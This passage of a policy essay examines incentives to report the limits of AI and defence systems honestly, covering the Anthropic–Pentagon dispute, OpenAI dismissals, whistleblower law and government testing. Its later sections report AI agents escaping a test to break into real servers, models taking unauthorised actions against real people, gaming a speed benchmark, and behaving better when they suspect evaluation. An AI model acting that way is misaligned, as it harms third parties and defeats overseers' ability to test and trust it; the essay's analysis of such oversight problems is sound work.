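|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 million | $343 million |
| 10% | $60 million | $171 million |
| 25% | $24 million | $69 million |
| 50% | $12 million | $34 million |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter a violation that gains a company $6 million, even if the state caught every offender. A price reduction under the Truth in Negotiations Act is also weak, because a company that overcharges by $10 million and has a 10% chance of repaying it expects to keep $9 million. Triple damages under the False Claims Act are stronger, but on their own they deter such an overcharge only if the chance of paying them is above one in three.

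Nobody knows the chance of being caught. Besides fines, companies fear legal costs, bad publicity and a ban on future government contracts. For a defence specialist, a ban could be worse than any fine. But very large penalties would frighten honest companies too, since a court can mistake an error for a lie. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 25% cuts the penalty needed to deter false claims by four-fifths, and better testing would raise that chance without making honest mistakes more dangerous for companies.

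Being candid about a system's limits costs a company money even when no court is involved. Suppose the same company reports that its system fails in heavy rain, and its chance of winning falls from 20% to 10%. It loses $4 million on average, and no law entitles it to compensation.

### A resignation in 1985

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, could be candid at little risk to himself. In 1985 the organisation running the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, paid him $1,000 a day to serve on a panel about the computing the shield would need. He resigned that June and sent eight short papers explaining why.

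Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time it was used, against weapons and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know in advance. Ordinary military software becomes dependable as users find faults and programmers correct them, but nobody could test this software realistically without a nuclear war, and a battle lasting minutes would leave no time to fix mistakes. He had long advised the US Navy on software and did not object to defence work in general. He later wrote that some colleagues privately shared his doubts but thought the money would be good for computer science.

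The panel publicly disagreed with Parnas, reporting in December that the software was feasible if designers split the system into parts that could work with little coordination. Such a design answered some of his objections about size and complexity, but no design could make a realistic test possible. Parnas lost the consulting fee but kept his professorship, and American Scientist published his papers. A contractor's engineer who wrote the same papers would have risked their career.

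### Anthropic's two limits

A company can also refuse to sell its AI for a use it considers unsafe, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While those limits were in force, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

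In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said Anthropic must remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in emails that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

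This was an unusual thing for a seller to say about its own product, and under cheap-talk theory it deserves weight because the company risked losing a large customer by saying it. But the statement gave no failure rate, so officials could not compare Claude with a rival model or a human crew. The company defended its limit on surveillance mainly on grounds of law and democratic values, which an error rate can't settle. It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended.

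### The Pentagon's case for all lawful uses

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, without needing a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said it needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", Claims Journal reported. Emails between Michael and Amodei came out in court. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) interprets them as a dispute over who decides how the military uses frontier AI.

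Michael's strongest example was a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If that is right, an officer under missile attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty.

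Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

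Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering. It said it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems, and that its limits existed only in writing. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in the California case. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need newer ones.

At a meeting on 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" those concerns. Anthropic's head of policy gave this account, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

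Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. He also told military contractors to stop all business with it, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

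### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his actions in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

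The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company could be a risk even if its motives were good. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

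Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being called a threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

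The label under the 2018 law remains in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

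The courts' disagreement matters to any company deciding whether to report a limit. If Judge Lin is right, the government punished a company for speaking, but if the majority is right, a company can safely call its model unreliable as long as it still signs the contract. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its Pentagon work, because Judge Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

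A supplier can accept "any lawful use" without claiming that its model is reliable in every such use. But Hegseth's comparison of Anthropic with the other vendors showed them that they could lose business by raising the question of reliability. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might not survive a comparable loss.

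### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have less power to resist than companies do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

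| | What OpenAI says | What the researchers say |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |
| Korbak | It did not link the dismissals to METR | A manager said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Wang | It found a pattern of misconduct among the three | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email; she says it gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |
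| Safety | The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | The way OpenAI handled the firings has made other staff afraid to speak |

Most of these details come from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) is the source for two of OpenAI's statements and for the letter's point that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three researchers also deny leaking to a news site concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

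The accounts may partly describe the same events. Someone who passes internal material to an outside evaluator could be doing the job properly, breaking a confidentiality rule, or both. OpenAI has published no specific evidence, and Korbak says he was told the reason only verbally. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private, but outsiders then can't tell whether it punished someone for being candid or for being careless.

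The dismissals could affect what governments learn even if OpenAI was right about all three. METR depends on OpenAI staff to answer its questions, and they now know that three colleagues lost their jobs without a public explanation. But METR had already published a detailed report on the incident in August, so OpenAI had not prevented outside scrutiny. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at the company.

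### What whistleblower laws protect

An engineer at a defence contractor has the clearest protection. Federal law forbids the contractor to punish employees who report lawbreaking, gross waste or mismanagement on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, the officials overseeing the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not to the press. The False Claims Act also provides double back pay for employees who are punished for trying to stop a fraud on the government.

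Most federal employees have similar rights under a separate law. Intelligence agency staff and contractors have narrower rights and must use approved channels for classified information. Britain's main whistleblower law excludes members of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

California's SB 53 added whistleblower protections for employees of frontier labs, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who heard a colleague mislead a general would not qualify. However, an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities.

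Korbak's work would probably have made him eligible for protection under SB 53, but the law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to METR. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

All these laws focus on wrongdoing and danger, but many limits of an AI system involve neither. Suppose an engineer tells a programme manager that a logistics model will save two hours a week, while the company's brochure promises ten. If the brochure is an honest forecast, nobody has broken a law, wasted a large amount of money or endangered the public. So the company could probably dismiss the engineer for losing the sale.

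## How can a government check a claim, and what should a report contain?

A government that can test a system itself depends less on whether the seller's engineers are willing to speak up. The United States has had an independent office for testing weapons since 1983. According to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published, Congress created it after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, and the Senate backed the idea 91 to 5. The bodies that test general-purpose AI models are newer, and they have mostly had to ask the labs for access.

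### The Pentagon's testers

The US armed services run their own operational tests. For the programmes it oversees, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans, has a legal right to the data, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't go beyond low-rate production until the office has reported on it. But the office can't stop a purchase, so an unfavourable report has an effect only if a legislator or an official who controls a budget acts on it.

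In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. Congressional auditors reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Warren's letter, citing another page of the same audit, puts the starting figure at 126. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. If the starting figure was 89, the office had about three programmes per post before the order, nearly six just after it, and almost four in January.

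Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months. These staff had a reason to stress the damage, because their colleagues had just been dismissed. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but warns of a risk that weapons will reach troops with unrecorded faults.

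Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office's list already included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them. Some of the office's staff feared that the military services could use the route to avoid tests.

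By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed from its website all its unclassified annual reports, which were the easiest way for outsiders to compare a contractor's marketing with test results. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the removal led members of Congress to demand an explanation.

A separate office promotes what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported in October that auditors found the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible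 AI were incomplete in April. It also reports that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing.

The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that February, or 126 for each person then working in the office. With seven more people, there would have been about 38 each. The military services do most of the checking themselves, so the office did not have to examine every use, but services that needed help had few people to ask. The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three could not say whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers disclosed too little about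 their models' data and algorithms. Ten cases are too few to represent all 378, but they show that gaps in oversight exist.

The office's independence is also limited. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the office's task as streamlining rules and speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment. Since August 2025 its parent organisation has answered to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the push to adopt AI quickly. Its testers therefore have to report bad results to the official whose programme those results would delay.

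### Who tests the frontier labs' models?

The US government can check claims about open Chinese models more freely than claims about unreleased American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, can test an open model without anyone's consent. Its first testing agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 when CAISI had a different name, were voluntary.

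Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It tests models before and after release and works with Britain's cyber-defence centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It can also get more access to a model than a customer has. In a test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that the company puts on its public models.

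That test also showed that testing can do harm. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, its usual practice at the time, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since ended the practice. Testers of dangerous systems need supervision too. Using an isolated network makes a test safer but less realistic.

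Private evaluators have no legal powers. METR, a non-profit, has said it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. A lab still decides what METR sees, and sometimes publishes the findings itself. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 as a section of Anthropic's system card, the document a lab publishes with a new model.

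| Tester | Source of its access | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Law, for weapons programmes on its list | A defence secretary who can cut its staff |
| CAISI | Agreements with labs; downloads of open models | The labs' cooperation and the Commerce Department |
| AISI | Agreements with labs; downloads of open models | The labs' cooperation and US export rules |
| METR | Agreements with labs | The labs' cooperation and its donors |

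These bodies may not fully test a chatbot on a military network. CAISI, AISI and METR mainly measure what a model can do, and DOT&E developed its methods around weapons that stay the same for years. Someone still has to test whether an intelligence officer works better with the chatbot than without it.

### What did the 2026 defence act change?

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA*, a summary from the Congressional Research Service. Four sections of the act affect testing.

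| Section | Change |
|---|---|
| 218 | Opens an alternative testing route to some software and fast-moving programmes, without guaranteeing it to them |
| 224 | Adds oversight of some test programmes |
| 904 | Requires the defence secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties |
| 1533 | Creates a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 |

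War on the Rocks describes the first two changes, and Warren's letter describes the third. The act loosened testing for some programmes but required the Pentagon to fund its testers. Warren and her co-author argue that the Pentagon is not meeting the funding requirement.

There is a good case for testing software faster. A House committee report quoted in AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Text Outlines Acquisition Reform* calls the Pentagon's buying system "broken and too slow, rigid and bureaucratic". If a test takes nine months and a lab releases a new model every three, the tested model is three versions old when the report arrives. Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon should have removed many barriers sooner, and that testing a system only once doesn't suit models that keep changing.

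Toh and Gledhill argued against looser testing in October 2025, when the act was still a bill. The Senate's version would have replaced fixed requirements and milestones with a flexible process that relied heavily on contractors' own tests, and it would have weakened the distinction between developmental and operational testing. Toh and Gledhill want to keep the two separate because a contractor can describe any failure as a normal part of development if one event serves both purposes. Their objections apply to the enacted route only as far as it kept those features, and the Senate's bill for 2027, as listed by Bill Sponsor, already proposed to revise that route.

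Skipping early work doesn't reliably save time, either. GAO found that nine programmes that joined the fast-track route since 2018 with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can be self-defeating, because soldiers who meet unexpected failures stop trusting a model and work around it. They also criticise a June 2026 presidential memorandum that made AI reliability one of its four main aims but named no office to ensure it and provided no money. A month earlier, the Pentagon had raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

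A government can test quickly without leaving the testing to the seller. In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help to plan a programme from the start, test repeatedly in short cycles, and keep asking users what they think. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, it had acted on none of them by August 2026. For an AI model, testers could run every new version overnight on questions the lab has never seen, and call in soldiers for a full trial only when the results or the intended use change. The framework required by section 1533 could set this up, but by its deadline the Pentagon will have spent about 17 months under an order to adopt new models within 30 days.

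### What tests can miss

Benchmarks that are too easy, or whose questions have leaked, make models look more alike than they are. A capable model can also exploit flaws in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher asked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to make some code run faster, using a public benchmark task with known flaws. The model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the test timed. A buyer who saw only the score would have concluded that the model had made the code faster.

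Realistic tests need a lot of data. To measure a miss rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 456 real launchers. If one object in a hundred is a launcher, a representative sample would have to contain about 45,600 objects. Testers usually collect extra launchers instead, which is a sensible way to measure misses but inflates the share of alarms that are correct. A test sample also can't include decoys that an enemy has not yet built.

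Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating a test. The government can't publish the images that fooled a target-finding system, but it could often publish how many images it used, who chose them, and how much help the operators had. A second team with clearances that reports to a different official could check the rest.

A further problem is that language models may recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it.

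A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would in real use. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results.

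The researcher who found the timing trick also tried to measure such a change. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and the researcher called it very tentative. Still, it suggests that an official who relies on obvious tests could underestimate how often a model cheats by a factor of about five.

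Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. After the British incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

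A tester can reduce the problem by running the same task with and without signs of a test and reporting both results. Records of the model's performance in real use are better still. The problem doesn't affect the launcher detector, which sorts images and has no information about where they came from.

### Do better reporting rules work?

Intelligence Community Directive 203 already sets rules for how American intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Its 2015 version ties seven levels of probability to fixed ranges, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from assumptions. They may not combine an event's probability with their level of confidence, which is based on the evidence, in one sentence, because the two are easy to confuse. An analyst could write that a model will very likely pass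 its test by June, and then explain that confidence is low because the forecast rests on two earlier versions.

The directive covers intelligence analysts, so labs and contractors can still use terms like "soon" and "highly reliable". A government could require the directive's language in proposals and briefings, and it should include the numerical range beside each term. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Readers interpreted the terms as the directive intends 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a separate table helped much less.

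There is some evidence that analysts who use numbers can be accurate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they were very good, though often underconfident. The study can't show that writing down probabilities caused the accuracy, and the analysts weren't selling anything.

A government can check a sponsor's optimism by forecasting from the results of similar past projects. Suppose a sponsor promises an AI system for $100 million in 24 months. The 95 major weapons programmes that auditors examined in 2008 had on average cost 26% more than first estimated and run 21 months late. Applying those averages to this system gives $126 million and 45 months. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared this method with two common alternatives on data from real projects and found it the most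 accurate for both cost and time. Choosing the comparison is hard, because large weapons are a crude guide to software and a sponsor who picks the past projects can choose flattering ones. The method also suits deliveries better than progress in AI models, where the record of recent forecasts suggests that change comes faster than predicted.

Governments could also score labs' forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a lab privately thinks its next model has a 70% chance of passing a test by June, it can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and a worse score of 0.25 if it reports 90%.

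| What the lab tells officials | Score if the model passes | Score if it fails | Average score the lab should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Honest forecasts score better on average, but the lab that exaggerates gets the better score seven times in ten, so a single successful forecast is almost no evidence of good judgement. Officials need dozens of scored forecasts from each source, on questions with dates and clear outcomes. In tournaments run by the US intelligence community's research agency from 2011 to 2015, training that took less than an hour improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% a year, according to Chang and colleagues (2016). Good scores on elections and wars may not carry over to AI, as the superforecasters found.

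Disclosing an adviser's financial interests can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the experimenters disclosed this, those advisers exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A committee that learns an adviser owns shares therefore still needs to consult someone who owns none. It is safer to exclude the adviser from decisions about a particular product.

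Preparing for an outside review can expose errors before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. A red team, which has permission to attack a system, can also expose errors. Any weakness it finds is strong evidence, but if it finds nothing, the reader needs to know how many people tried, for how long, and with what access, because a small team with little time could miss serious flaws.

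A government can also withhold payment until a system produces results. The Pentagon's research agency tried this with driverless vehicles in 2004, offering $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a desert course fastest. No vehicle got further than eight miles, and the agency kept the prize. The next year it offered $2 million and gave teams the route only two hours before the start. Five vehicles completed the 132 miles. The late notice gave teams less chance to prepare for a specific test than a contractor had in the 1980s, when it prepared its vehicle for a series of staged demonstrations. The race still didn't test how the vehicles would perform in traffic or against an enemy.

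Guajardo and colleagues (2012) found that one manufacturer's aircraft engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under maintenance contracts in which customers paid for working engines than under those in which they paid for each repair. An agency could similarly withhold part of an AI supplier's fee until the system passes a trial that the supplier did not design. But small companies may be unable to wait for full payment, and any supplier will aim at whatever the trial measures. Agencies will also have to learn which contract terms work, and GAO found that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to collect such lessons from their AI contracts.

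### "95% accurate", rewritten

In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every AI model should come with a "model card", a short document about its uses, tests and limits. The idea spread widely, but many developers fill in only part of the card. Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those most often left empty. Buyers don't penalize these omissions enough. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people were not suspicious enough when a sender chose to withhold information. A government should therefore set the headings itself and reject any report that leaves a section blank.

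Here is how such a report might look for the imaginary launcher detector, whose seller says only that it is "95% accurate".

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Marks possible missile launchers in satellite images for an analyst to check. The results apply to version 3 only. |
| Conditions | 500 launchers and 10,000 other objects, in clear daylight images from two regions. The company had not seen the images. |
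| Launchers missed | 25 of 500, or 5% (95% interval: 3–7%) |
| False alarms | 500 of the 10,000 other objects, or 5% (95% interval: 4.6–5.4%) |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 49% in this test, where one object in 21 was a launcher. About 16% if one in 100 is a launcher, and under 2% if one in 1,000 is. |
| Tester | A government test unit, which chose the images and ran the system without the company's staff |
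| Interests | The company will receive $6 million if the ministry buys the system. The unit's head does not report to the official in charge of the purchase. |
| Not tested | Decoys, camouflage, snow, night images, other regions, and whether analysts find launchers faster with the system than without it |
| Forecast | In similar images, the system will very likely (80–95%) miss fewer than one launcher in ten. Confidence is moderate, because only one test supports this. |

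The "Not tested" entry would be the most useful to an enemy, because it suggests where to hide a launcher. The ministry may have to leave it out of the public version, but the commander who uses the system and the legislators who fund it need to see it.
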